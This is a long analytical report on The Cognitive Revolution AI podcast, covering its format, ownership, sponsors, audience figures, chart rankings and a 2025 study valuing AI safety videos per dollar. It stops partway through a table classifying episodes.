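# The audience, reach and influence of The Cognitive Revolution podcast

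## The show, its owners and how its episodes are distributed

The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz has hosted it since its first episode on 3 February 2023. He founded Waymark, which makes software that creates video advertisements for local businesses, and ran it for six years before turning to podcasting full time. He was also on the OpenAI red team that tested GPT-4 before its public release, as his interviewers recall in *Success without Dignity?*, a spring 2026 episode of the podcast. According to its *About* page, the podcast aims to help business, policy and academic leaders keep up with AI.

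Labenz's original co-host was Erik Torenberg, an investor who had helped build the start-up listing site Product Hunt. Torenberg's company Turpentine published the show in a network of podcasts for people in the technology business. The show was then called *The Cognitive Revolution: How AI Changes Everything*, and Winamp's *The Cognitive Revolution* listing still uses that title. Torenberg is still listed as a host in the feed's description, but Pod Engine, a company that tracks podcasts, lists Labenz and Prakash Narayanan as the hosts in December 2026 on its *The Cognitive Revolution* page.

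### Format and output

A typical episode is one long conversation. Labenz opens with a prepared introduction, often giving his own view of the guest's argument, and then asks questions for an hour or more. The average length was 1 hour 37 minutes in February 2026, according to Torenberg and Labenz's listing on the directory Ivy. In autumn 2023 an interview with Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, took just under an hour, and one with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took almost two. Labenz shares his questions in advance and lets guests review the edit and ask for further cuts, as he described in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* (June 2025). These terms probably make it easier to book people whose employers are nervous about interviews.

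Pod Engine lists the show under business, but its guests range more widely. In late November 2026, Labenz published a conversation with Fabian Hedin, chief technology officer of the app-building company Lovable. A week earlier, he had published one with Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, two former AI advisers to President Biden, about using an American lead over China to work on safety.

Torenberg and Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution* has averaged two episodes a week since launch. GetPodcast listed 292 episodes in early November 2025, and Pod Engine counted 405 in the public feed on 1 December 2026, an increase of 113 in about 56 weeks.

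The counts from the months in between are less consistent. Ivy had 323 episodes on 25 February 2026, and Torenberg and Labenz's listing on Castbox had 327 in mid-April. That would mean four new episodes in seven weeks, when the show was otherwise releasing about two a week. My Podcast Data's *The Cognitive Revolution* page then had 352 in June. The counts more likely differ because the directories hold different copies of the feed than because Labenz nearly stopped publishing in March. Some directories refresh slowly, and they can differ in how they treat duplicates or withdrawn episodes, so a gap of about ten episodes between two directories means little.

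The labels for how often the show publishes are less reliable. The show's own description uses "biweekly", which can mean twice a week or once every two weeks, but only twice a week fits the episode counts. Pod Engine labels the show weekly, Ivy lists it as "weekdays", and My Podcast Data gives one episode every four days. Dividing the number of episodes by the period they cover gives a better estimate.

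### How an episode reaches people

Each episode goes out first as an audio file on Megaphone, a podcast hosting service. Megaphone publishes a machine-readable list of episodes, called a feed, which Apple Podcasts, Spotify and the smaller apps use to offer the episodes to their users. Labenz also posts videos of the conversations on YouTube.

The show's website is a third place to get episodes. An episode's page has video and audio players, notes, chapter times, sponsor links and a full transcript. Software generates the transcripts, which come with a warning about possible errors in wording and in who is speaking. The transcript of *Success without Dignity?*, for example, misspells the host's name as "Lebens". Reading a transcript doesn't add to the download or view counts, so those counts leave out people who only read the episode.

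The show also exchanges cross-posts with other podcasts, which are episodes recorded for one podcast and published on another's feed as well. The early episodes in Mofibo's catalogue include a debate from *Moment of Zen* about the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and an episode from *The AI Breakdown*, a daily AI news podcast. In July 2024 Labenz cross-posted his guest appearance on *The Nick Halaris Show*. *Success without Dignity?* is also a cross-post. Two Yale students, Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo, interviewed Labenz for their podcast *The Intelligence Horizon*, and he published the recording on his own feed with a new introduction. The 405 episodes therefore include some in which Labenz is the guest and some that other people made.

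In the other direction, the sister podcast *Turpentine VC* released a Cognitive Revolution interview to its own listeners as *a16z's Voice AI Investment Strategy*. Such a cross-post can reach people who never open The Cognitive Revolution's feed, but their downloads count for the other show. In 2024 the notes to Labenz's episodes also advertised other podcasts in the network, such as *This Won't Last* and *History 102*, and *Turpentine VC* recommended his.

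### AI:AM

Live broadcasts are the show's newest format. Labenz held his first, a review of the year, at the end of 2025 and released it in parts, beginning with the episode *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*. On 11 February 2026, he and Narayanan, a friend who posts on X as @8teAPi, streamed for four hours with six guests and published the stream as two episodes. In the episode *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, Labenz said he wanted to deliver analysis faster because the field was moving so quickly, and asked listeners whether they got as much from the shorter interviews as from the long ones.

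The format got its name in April 2026, at the pair's third joint stream. Labenz said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM* that the streams would stay on the main feed "until further notice" and might later become a separate show. The daily version began on Monday 1 June 2026 with its own feed, Narayanan and Labenz's *AI:AM* (2026). It opened with a segment on why anyone needed a daily AI show. The two hosts broadcast on ten of the thirteen weekdays from 1 to 17 June, for two to nearly three hours each time.

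Subscribers to the main feed got a weekly selection instead. The first, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), came out on 6 June and lasted 82 minutes. At the end of that month, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026), Labenz committed to broadcasting on most weekday mornings only "at least through June", but the broadcasts continued into July. After a relaunch on 17 August, the hosts broadcast on four mornings in the first week and three in the second. The autumn schedule is harder to establish, but the series was still going on 26 November 2026, when the main feed carried an AI:AM episode.

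AI does much of the production work. Narayanan built the broadcasting studio by having AI write the code, and in June the hosts let Anthropic's model Fable openly use Labenz's account to find and invite guests. By July, AI tools were selecting, scripting and assembling the weekly highlights, and a clone of Labenz's voice was narrating them, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*. Each set of highlights counts as one episode, just as a two-hour interview does, so the 2026 episode count is a poor measure of how many full-length interviews Labenz did that year.

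### Who owns the show

On 21 April 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced that it was buying Turpentine and making Torenberg a general partner, which gave him a role in choosing the firm's investments. *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) presents the purchase as a way to expand the firm's own media and network efforts. In *Joining a16z*, Torenberg promised that "the shows will continue" and that their hosts would have more resources. Neither text mentions The Cognitive Revolution.

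It is unclear whether the show itself changed hands. It had close ties to Turpentine. Its 2023 credits named a Turpentine producer, listed Torenberg as an executive producer, and gave a Turpentine email address for potential sponsors. In 2024 one advertiser, the recruiting firm Squad, told listeners to mention "Turpentine" to skip its waiting list. The feed's description on Pod Engine still listed the show as part of the network in December 2026, but it also listed Torenberg as a host, so it may be out of date.

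The best evidence about who owns the show is the June 2025 episode, in which Labenz interviewed Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy. Labenz reminded listeners that a16z had recently acquired the network and read out the firm's legal notice, which describes Turpentine as "an acquisition of a16z Holdings". He did not say who owned The Cognitive Revolution, but he said that he alone was responsible for its guests, topics, questions and commentary, and that he had come under no pressure to have Perault on and received nothing in return. This is his own account, and it does not establish who owns the show, because a host can keep editorial control under either kind of ownership.

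Some later signs suggest a looser connection. The notes to *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, *Success without Dignity?* and *AI:AM #4*, all from 2026, have neither a Turpentine credit nor the a16z notice. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who evaluates AI safety projects for possible funding, published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* with cost figures Labenz had confirmed. He described the show as Labenz's podcast and mentioned no parent company, though ownership was not his subject. Podcast networks often produce shows and sell their advertising without owning them. Everything above is consistent with that arrangement, or with a sale of all or part of the show.

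Relations with the buyer stayed friendly. In October 2025 Torenberg interviewed Labenz on a16z's own podcast, in the episode *Is AI Slowing Down?* (Labenz and Torenberg, 2025).

### Who pays for it

The Cognitive Revolution earns its money from sponsors and YouTube, according to Abramovitch, and needs no donations. On its *Sponsor Our Show* page, it offers advertisers an audience of founders, investors, executives and "high net-worth individuals", and seeks long-term partners.

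Sponsors mostly buy host-read advertisements, which the host speaks during the episode. In *AI:AM #4*, a message for Mercury, a financial technology company, runs for nearly two minutes before the first interview. Labenz tells listeners that he has connected AI to nearly every part of his life and has given his AI agents Mercury payment cards with low limits. He explains why he prefers Mercury's new conversational tool to having an agent use a bank's website, says he is impressed, and ends with the required notice that Mercury is not a bank. The message is as much a personal recommendation as a product description, which is usually why advertisers like the format. Other messages come in breaks during the conversation. The first part of the February 2026 live show had two breaks, for four sponsors, which took about six minutes of an hour and a half, according to the chapter times.

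Business software companies have been the steadiest sponsors. Oracle's cloud service and its accounting product NetSuite sponsored the Perault episode in June 2025, along with AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting AI agents. In September 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's episode notes listed Google Gemini, Oracle, Shopify and Notion as sponsors. Shopify also sponsored the year-end live show, along with Tasklet, a start-up that sells an AI agent for office work. Tasklet remained a sponsor in 2026, joined by Blitzy (automated programming), Serval (automated IT support) and VCX, a fund that lets the public invest in private technology companies.

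Two sponsors also develop models that Labenz and his guests discuss. Google advertised Gemini in 2025 and its research tool NotebookLM in spring 2026. Anthropic advertised its assistant Claude on *Success without Dignity?* and was still doing so in late June, with a web link made for the show's listeners.

Organisations concerned with AI risk have also bought advertising time on the show. GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, used the February 2026 live show to recruit researchers, and in 2024 the careers charity 80,000 Hours offered listeners free advice on working on AI. Torenberg and Labenz's notes to the second part of the year-end show included an appeal to "AI builders" to consider the MATS fellowship, which trains people for AI safety research. Torenberg and Labenz labelled the appeal a public service announcement, so it may not have been a paid advertisement.

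### What the audience figures count

Four kinds of number are commonly used to describe a podcast's size, and none is a count of people. A download is one request for an episode's audio file. Many apps automatically download new episodes for anyone who follows a show, so a download can happen without any listening, and a person who uses both a phone and a laptop may generate two. A view is one counted play of a YouTube video, whether the viewer looked for the video or saw it through paid promotion. The view total does not show how long anyone watched.

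A subscriber is an account that follows the show on one platform. The 509 Castbox subscribers are Castbox users only, and someone who follows the show on both Castbox and YouTube is counted in both totals. Subscribers do not necessarily listen, and many people listen without subscribing. A rating is a score out of five stars that a user chooses to leave. Pod Engine averages the ratings from Spotify and Apple's American store, giving more weight to the platform with more ratings, and warns that the number of ratings is not the number of listeners.

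## Audience figures and standing among AI podcasts

### What advertisers are told

The Cognitive Revolution gets more than 500,000 downloads a month and has more than 34,000 YouTube subscribers, according to *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, the show's listing on the online advertising marketplace BuySellAds as of January 2026. The listing puts 55% of viewers in the United States. It gives the audience as 88% male and 8% female, with 58% between 28 and 44 and 42% with a household income above $200,000.

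These are a seller's figures, and BuySellAds gives no method, date or measurement period for them. They may be older than the page, because its list of past sponsors includes Oracle, Shopify and NetSuite but not Google or Notion, which were both advertising on the show by September 2025. A seller also has a reason to pick a good month or a generous definition. The figures may still be accurate, but nobody outside the business can check them.

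The demographic figures may also describe different groups of people. The American share refers to "viewers", which suggests YouTube. The age and income shares refer to "readers", an odd word for a podcast audience. It may be left over from a newsletter template, or it may mean subscribers to the show's own newsletter. Podcast apps don't normally know household income, so that figure probably comes from a survey or a data company's estimate. If it was a survey, the result depends heavily on who answered.

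The Cognitive Revolution's sponsor page lists founders, investors, executives, "avid technologists" and "media operators" among the podcast's audience, but gives no figures for any of these groups. The listing doesn't break down the audience by occupation either. An income above $200,000 could belong to a founder or an investor, but also to a household with two American software engineers. The published figures therefore can't show what share of the audience runs companies and what share writes code.

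The BuySellAds listing offers host-read advertisements and, at a price available on request, a "custom podcast interview" with the client or an influencer in a chosen field. BuySellAds gives no example of such an episode, so it is unclear whether anyone has bought one.

### From downloads to people

The show has published about 8.8 episodes a month since its launch. If every one of the 500,000 monthly downloads went to a new episode, each episode would get about 57,000:

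500,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 57,000

The real figure is lower because some people download older episodes, of which there were more than 300 by January 2026. Older episodes can account for a substantial share of downloads for podcasts with a large back catalogue, but the show has not published its share. A new episode would get about 45,000 downloads if a fifth of the total went to older episodes, and about 28,000 if half did.

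The same division gives a low-end estimate of the audience's size. A follower whose app downloads every new episode generates almost nine downloads a month, so about 57,000 such followers would account for the advertised total. If people mostly choose one or two episodes a month, that total would represent several hundred thousand people. The monthly total is compatible with both, though the difference would matter a great deal to a sponsor.

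### The YouTube average

YouTube's view count is easier to check because the platform displays it publicly. Pod Engine recorded a total of 20,469,511 views for the show as of 1 December 2026. That averages about 50,000 views per episode over 405 episodes, roughly one and a half times the advertised number of subscribers.

A channel can have many views and few subscribers for several ordinary reasons. YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel. A famous guest can attract viewers who search for the guest and never come back. Paid promotion can also add many views and few subscribers, though how much it contributed here is disputed. In addition, the subscriber figure is at least ten months older than the view count, and the channel may have grown in between.

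The calculation also assumes one video per episode. Any short clips on the channel would add to the total but not to the 405 episodes, so the average for a full conversation would be below 50,000.

Even a correct average could be far from what a typical episode gets. If 20 videos had attracted 15 million of the views, the other 385 would share about 5.5 million, or about 14,000 each, and the average would still be 50,000. These numbers are invented, but online video audiences are usually lopsided in this way. A guest deciding whether to appear would learn more from the median, the view count of the middle-ranked episode.

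The YouTube total averages about 445,000 views a month over the 46 months since launch, not far below the 500,000 downloads in the listing. This may well be a coincidence, but BuySellAds doesn't define a download. If its figure includes video views, the audio audience could be quite small, and adding the two figures would count some views twice.

### Ratings and chart positions

In mid-November 2026 the show had 246 ratings on the two largest podcast apps, with an average of 4.6 stars. Spotify users had left 145 of them, averaging 4.7, and Apple Podcasts users in the United States had left 101, averaging 4.5. The total is very small beside any plausible estimate of the audience, and is less than half of one percent if the audience is 57,000.

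People who rate the show are also judging different things. Rephonic, a podcast-tracking company, compiled a page on *The Cognitive Revolution* around December 2025. Its reviews include a five-star one prompted by a single episode, about how Labenz was using AI to help his son, and a one-star one about a single episode on education. A listener in Germany gave three stars because there seemed to be "more sponsors than content". Reviewers also disagree about the host. On Reason.fm, a site that tracks Apple's charts, one praises Labenz's long monologues, while another complains that he talks for two-thirds of the show and should learn from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.

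Pod Engine also gives the show an "authority score" of 98 out of 100, based on how its public data ranks against that of every other podcast Pod Engine scores. Many podcasts are tiny, so a high score mostly distinguishes the show from those and is little help in comparing it with other well-known AI podcasts.

Podcast charts rank shows by recent activity and don't give listener numbers. The Cognitive Revolution was 98th in Apple's American technology chart in November 2025, according to Reason.fm's seven-day ranking, and 91st about a month later, according to Rephonic. Between 17 and 21 June 2026 it moved between 83rd and 90th, according to My Podcast Data, which had no recent Spotify ranking for it. On the dates with available figures, the show was near the bottom of the chart's top 100.

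Its chart positions abroad have varied much more. In Britain it climbed from 95th to 71st in two days that June. In Canada it was 228th around December and 65th in June. These jumps are weak evidence of growth, because a modest number of extra listeners can probably move a show a long way when it is far down a chart, especially in a smaller country. A separate podcast with a nearly identical name, ranked 204th in the American chart on Rephonic, is easy to confuse with this one.

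### Compared with other AI podcasts

*Dwarkesh Podcast*, in which Patel interviews AI researchers, economists and historians, is clearly much bigger. On 15 June 2026 it was 19th in Apple's American technology chart and 7th in Spotify's, according to My Podcast Data. Two days later The Cognitive Revolution was 83rd on Apple. Patel's YouTube channel had 1.2 million followers in February 2026, according to LunarCrush, which tracks social media accounts. That is about 35 times the figure in the Cognitive Revolution listing a month earlier.

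The gap is smaller on the podcast app Castbox, where Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* had 3,596 subscribers in March 2026, according to its Castbox page, about seven times The Cognitive Revolution's 509. Patel's advantage is evidently greatest in video, so comparing the shows only on YouTube would exaggerate the difference between their audio audiences.

Three other shows are closer in size. *Latent Space* is made by and for AI engineers. The investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo host *No Priors*, and Tim Scarfe hosts *Machine Learning Street Talk*, which leans towards research and the philosophy of mind. The table uses Rephonic's pages for these three shows and The Cognitive Revolution. The dates are approximate.

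| Podcast | Ratings | Average | Apple US technology chart | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cognitive Revolution | 264 | 4.7 | 91 | December 2025 |
| Machine Learning Street Talk | 706 | 4.8 | 121 | January 2026 |
| No Priors | 352 | 4.4 | 54 | March 2026 |
| Latent Space | 368 | 4.7 | 45 | May 2026 |

Rephonic collects ratings from more apps than Pod Engine does, which is probably why it listed 264 ratings for The Cognitive Revolution a year before Pod Engine listed 246. The numbers in the table can be compared with each other but not with Pod Engine's.

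The four podcasts rank differently on the two measures. *The Cognitive Revolution* has the fewest ratings, but it was 30 places above *Machine Learning Street Talk* in the chart, which had nearly three times as many ratings. Age explains at least part of this difference. *Machine Learning Street Talk* is about three years older, and ratings accumulate over a show's lifetime, while chart position depends on recent activity.

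*Latent Space* leads *The Cognitive Revolution* more consistently. Reason.fm ranked it 54th in April 2026 and Rephonic ranked it 45th about a month later, while *The Cognitive Revolution* was in the eighties or at 90th in June. The two are closer on YouTube, where Summify listed 46,000 subscribers for *Latent Space* in March 2026, about a third more than the 34,000 listed for *The Cognitive Revolution*.

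Rephonic also lists five podcasts with a similar audience for each show. For The Cognitive Revolution, these are *No Priors*, *Machine Learning Street Talk*, *Dwarkesh Podcast*, *This Day in AI* and *Practical AI*. The Cognitive Revolution doesn't appear in the lists for *Latent Space*, *No Priors* or *Machine Learning Street Talk*. This fits a smaller show in the same field, since many of its listeners would also follow the bigger shows but few of their listeners would follow it. Rephonic doesn't explain how it measures overlap, so the lists are only weak evidence, but they suggest that the show shares listeners with both a podcast by investors and one for people interested in research.

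### Why the largest claims don't compare

*Latent Space* describes itself as having had "over 10 million readers and listeners" in 2025. That number is not directly comparable with *The Cognitive Revolution*'s figure of 500,000 downloads a month, because it covers a whole year and includes people who read the *Latent Space* newsletter and may never have played an episode.

The two figures aren't directly comparable even when converted to the same period. Ten million a year is about 830,000 a month, compared with 500,000 downloads a month, but the first figure combines reading with listening and the second is supposed to count audio files. It is also unclear whether someone who read the newsletter every week in 2025 counts once in the 10 million or 52 times. If it is 52, the number of different people could be far below 10 million.

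*Latent Space* has also changed the unit it uses to report its audience. Its show description claimed over 1 million "visitors" for 2023, according to My Podcast Data, and over 2 million "readers and listeners" for 2024, according to Podnews. The increase from 2 million to 10 million in one year could be real growth, a broader way of counting, or both.

Even if every podcast published its monthly downloads, they would be an imperfect comparison, because a show that releases more episodes gets more downloads from the same audience. According to My Podcast Data, Patel releases an episode every 19 days on average, or about 1.6 a month, compared with 8.8 for The Cognitive Revolution. If both shows had the same number of followers and every follower downloaded every episode, The Cognitive Revolution would have more than five times as many downloads a month. Downloads per episode in the first 30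 days after release would be a fairer measure.

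## A 2025 attempt to value the show's videos as safety communication

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short videos about AI safety, asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health charities (Trazzi, 2025). The researcher Michael Dickens replied that such estimates would require making up numbers for very uncertain inputs, and that changing those numbers would radically change the results. He still thought people should try more often. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, said he would probably publish some "very rudimentary" results soon.

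A week later, on 12 September, Abramovitch and Chen published estimates of how much worthwhile viewing YouTube channels about AI safety, including The Cognitive Revolution, produced per dollar. Both had some stake in the results. Abramovitch chooses grants for Manifund, which had already funded AI safety videos, and Chen was considering running a fellowship for people who make them. Mox, the San Francisco venue he had in mind, used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its pitch for the fellowship.

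### How the score works

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM. It starts with the minutes people spent watching and multiplies them by three weights:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

A channel's score is the result divided by the cost in dollars. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths with a script and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. When a channel's owner sent him real viewing figures, he used those.

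Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It is higher for viewers who have more influence or money, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expected most channels to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested a billion for an audience of only the American president.

Fidelity covers how important a video's message is and how well the video conveys it. The baseline is an average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If an evaluator would trade two minutes of another channel's videos for one minute of Miles's, the other channel gets a fidelity of 0.5.

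Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. For example, an evaluator who most wants people to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause and −1 to a video with the opposite of their preferred message.

The Cognitive Revolution got 6 for audience quality and 0.5 for fidelity. Its alignment can be worked out from a complaint by Trazzi, who pointed out that its total weight was 12 times the 0.2 given to his own YouTube channel. That makes the total about 2.4 and the alignment about 0.8:

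6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

An alignment of 0.8 is generous for a show with so many business interviews. The maximum is 1, so if episodes with no safety message scored zero, they could make up at most a fifth of the viewing.

Here is a made-up example. A 90-minute episode gets 1,000 views, and the average viewer watches 33% of it:

1,000 × 90 × 0.33 × 2.4 = 71,280 QAVM

Trazzi thought 33% was far too high for podcasts, because viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% on average. At that share the same episode is worth much less:

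1,000 × 90 × 0.12 × 2.4 = 25,920 QAVM

### What the show cost

Abramovitch estimated that the show cost $750,000 over two years, made up of $250,000 for production and $250,000 a year for Labenz's time. He subtracted $500,000 in revenue to get a net cost of $250,000.

Labenz had confirmed a lower total cost of about $500,000, half of it his salary. Abramovitch valued Labenz's time at more than that salary because of his experience. Without that adjustment, revenue would have cancelled out the costs, and calculating the score would have required dividing by zero. With Labenz's time at $375,000 a year, the net cost would double and the score would halve. The result depends heavily on a guess about what Labenz could earn elsewhere. Abramovitch wrote that the show's revenue "somewhat breaks my formulas" and that he was very open to changing the numbers.

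He named The Cognitive Revolution and Drew Spartz's channel AI Species among the most cost-effective, and linked their ranking to the money they earn. He also concluded that long podcasts did worse than videos of 5 to 30 minutes. The Cognitive Revolution is a long podcast, so its revenue must explain much of its high ranking.

The score is less useful to a donor deciding where to give, because it is an average over past spending. Abramovitch agreed that the value of the next dollar would probably be better to measure. A donation to a show that covers its own costs might achieve very little, or it might help the show reach many more people. The study doesn't distinguish between these cases.

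### Where the show ranked

Dickens thought the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. On the day the study appeared, he used its data to rank ten channels by views per dollar, and then by two averages that combined views with minutes. Every measure in the table except views per dollar is scaled so that the average channel scores 1. The viewer-minutes row is calculated from his other figures.

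| Measure | The Cognitive Revolution | Rank of 10 | Highest channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per dollar | 23 | 5 | Trazzi's TikTok, 217 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 1.7 | 3 | AI in Context, 2.5 |
| Ordinary average of the two | 1.16 | 4 | Trazzi's TikTok, 2.95 |
| Geometric average of the two | 1.02 | 4 | AI in Context, 1.55 |

None of these rankings uses the quality weights. The show does fairly well on all of them, but better on those that count minutes, as one would expect of a podcast with long episodes.

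The same data allow a rough estimate of the show's full score. Abramovitch credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 31.6 per dollar, which was a little under a quarter of the average in Dickens's data. That puts the average at about 135 and The Cognitive Revolution at about 230. Multiplying 230 by the show's weight of 2.4 gives roughly 550 QAVM per dollar, which is well above the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch reported for good channels and consistent with his placing the show near the top. The estimate assumes that Dickens used the show's net cost. If he used the full $750,000, the score after revenue would be three times as high.

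About 230 minutes and 23 views per dollar works out to about ten minutes per view. That is around a tenth of a typical episode, close to Trazzi's 12% and far from 33%. This suggests that the study used Labenz's own YouTube data, which he had sent to Abramovitch, so Trazzi's objection to the 33% assumption probably doesn't affect the show's score.

For comparison, 80,000 Hours reported that the first two long videos on its channel AI in Context cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of engagement, including staff time. That is about 545 and 154 minutes per dollar, before any quality weighting, so The Cognitive Revolution's 230 falls between them.

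Correcting other channels' figures could change the ranking substantially. The study used 17 million views for the podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel and that the podcast itself had about 1 million. That correction moves The Cognitive Revolution up to fourth in views per dollar.

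The show's place near the top depends on the accuracy of the data for the channels ranked around it, and Miles's correction weakens its position. The study's original figures give him a score of about 380. He replied that he had received only about $300,000, not $1 million, and that the study had left out his videos for the computer-science channel Computerphile, which would multiply his viewing by about four. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, but even at that cost the extra viewing would raise his score to at least 1,400.

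### The informal poll

While preparing the study, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first. The Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context were the next most common answers, but he gave no counts.

He asked the questions over three days. He polled about 46 people at Mox or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and messaged four others who worked in AI safety. When Trazzi questioned the results, Abramovitch conceded that the sample was biased towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi also thought the wording favoured Miles, who for years had been almost the only person to fit the description "AI safety YouTuber". The poll is decent evidence that people in that social circle know Labenz's show, but it doesn't measure how well known the show is among the founders and investors its advertising describes.

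The poll still affected the scores. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Because of the answers, he added the audience-quality weight and gave Miles 12, twice the figure for The Cognitive Revolution. He reported no similar career stories about Labenz's show.

Abramovitch left Dwarkesh Patel out of the comparison because he thought very few of Patel's videos counted as AI safety. Chen disagreed because Patel reaches such influential people. The Cognitive Revolution's good result therefore came from a comparison that excluded its largest competitor. One reader, Jamie Harris, suggested including Patel and using the weights to account for his other topics.

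### Whether the weights are fair

Trazzi had an obvious stake in the weights, but his example is a good one. Labenz had cross-posted Trazzi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans. Trazzi asked how a minute of The Cognitive Revolution could be worth 12 minutes of his own channel if Labenz was happy to publish the same material.

Abramovitch replied that readers should put in their own values and look at each weight separately. He said most of the difference in quality came from the audience. That partly addresses the complaint, because the same interview can reach more influential people on one channel than on another, but it doesn't justify the size of the gap. Trazzi's estimate for his channel was 2.7, more than 13 times Abramovitch's 0.2 and slightly above the show's 2.4. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed that 0.2 looked unreasonable.

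Income and advertising rates are more objective measures of an audience, and both favour The Cognitive Revolution. Abramovitch suggested income as a crude guide, which would put the average American at about 7. The audience incomes that the show advertises to sponsors would probably give it more than 6. Spartz preferred the price advertisers pay per thousand views, and said podcasters can charge much more than other long-form YouTubers. But neither measure shows whether an episode affects what viewers think about AI risk, since a rich viewer who only buys accounting software after watching is still valuable to a sponsor.

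### Views bought through promotion

Trazzi also said that a couple of the podcasts, which he didn't name, had inflated their views with paid promotion. He suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. He said that 50 likes on 20,000 views, or 0.25%, was 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people had found for themselves. If viewers gained through ads don't engage, he argued, the score mostly measures the price of YouTube advertising.

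In his reply, Abramovitch named The Cognitive Revolution as a show that pays to promote its videos. He saw no problem with this, because the spending counts as part of the show's costs and some viewers may discover a video they would otherwise have missed. He didn't say how much the show spent or how many views it bought.

His answer works only if the viewing time is real. He estimates that a promoted view costs about $0.03 and lasts about 15 seconds, so a dollar buys about 8 minutes. If an evaluator assumed that each of these viewers watched 33% of a 90-minute episode, the same dollar would appear to buy 990 minutes. Labenz supplied his actual viewing data, which largely prevents this error.

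Real data don't show how valuable those viewers are. The study applies the show's audience weight of 6 to every minute, without adjusting for whether a viewer searched for the episode or saw it as an advertisement. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if the two groups were equally valuable, since people who see an advertisement haven't chosen the video and may have little interest in it. Chen agreed that promoted viewers are usually worth less and said the question was how much to adjust for that, though he thought promotion might be a good way to reach people new to the subject. The average of ten minutes per view is also limited evidence of viewers' interest, because it could mean that most people watched for about ten minutes, or that a third watched for half an hour and the rest left almost immediately.

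### Viewers who are already persuaded

Matt Brooks, another commenter, argued for valuing the show's minutes less. He would rather have 20 million people watch Trazzi's videos for 25 seconds each than 500,000 people watch The Cognitive Revolution for half an hour, even though the second option produces nearly twice as many minutes. He gave no data on the show's audience, but he thought many of Labenz's viewers were already taking action on AI risk or just enjoyed the show, and that one more episode might introduce the idea to only about a thousand new people.

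Dickens suggested checking this with YouTube's data for channel owners, which shows how many views come from existing subscribers, so that an evaluator could give those views less weight. Abramovitch was less worried about repeat viewers. In his experience, people often follow these ideas for one to three years before making a major career change, so the later hours may be the ones that matter.

According to Chen, a safety video can introduce the subject, persuade someone to act, or inform people who already work on it. He thought short videos were better at introducing the subject and worse at the other two. Brooks's objection is strongest if the aim is to introduce new people to AI risk, and much weaker if the aim is to keep researchers and policy staff informed, because an interview can be useful to them without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

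### Watching and acting

A commenter called lilly compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out. The value of the nets depends on how many cases of malaria they prevent, and the study had no equivalent figure for videos. Abramovitch accepted that minutes were an imperfect stand-in. He wrote that a funder really wants to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He defended minutes by arguing that people rarely act on a video lasting less than a minute, while a long podcast or a book requires more of them.

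One of Trazzi's examples shows how poorly views can predict action. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video devoted to getting viewers to email their political representatives, which led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. According to Trazzi, people at the campaign group ControlAI said that its collaboration with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, produced far fewer emails. But ranking channels by emails would probably undervalue The Cognitive Revolution, because a gradual change of mind over many interviews is harder to count than an email.

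Surveys could measure more directly what viewers learn. Otto, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, said his organisation had surveyed people before and after they saw its media work and found that, on average, 22% changed their minds about AI as an existential risk and stayed persuaded. A later project proposal on Manifund would test the QAVM formula at small watch parties in Berkeley, with raters judging how accurate the videos are and how deeply viewers reflect on them. Neither gives a figure for The Cognitive Revolution.

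### The missing audio

The study counted only YouTube viewing, though Labenz told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from the audio version. Its cost and revenue figures, however, appear to cover the whole show, including audio. If people spend at least as many minutes listening as they do watching on YouTube, counting the listening time at the same weight would at least double the score.

Abramovitch wrote that he would analyse audio next, and books and articles later. At the end of September 2025 he added a short film, *Writing Doom*, to the unweighted results. In April 2026 a reader of Trazzi's original question asked what had become of the project. Chen pointed to the YouTube study and said Manifund had nothing else like it under way or planned.

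## Safety arguments for a technology audience, and criticisms of the framing

Nearly half of the 15 episodes in The Cognitive Revolution's feed between 11 April and 6 June 2026 were about products and business, and a fifth were about safety and policy. The table sorts them by main subject, based on the titles, summaries and lengths in Torenberg and Labenz's episode notes.

The products and business row includes advice on building and using AI tools, and interviews with executives about their own companies. The safety and policy row covers AI risk, regulation and careers in reducing risk. The science row covers research into how AI systems work, including whether they might be conscious. Three AI:AM episodes have their own row because each combines guests on unrelated subjects.

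| Main subject | Episodes | Hours | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and business | 7 | 11.8 | 37% |
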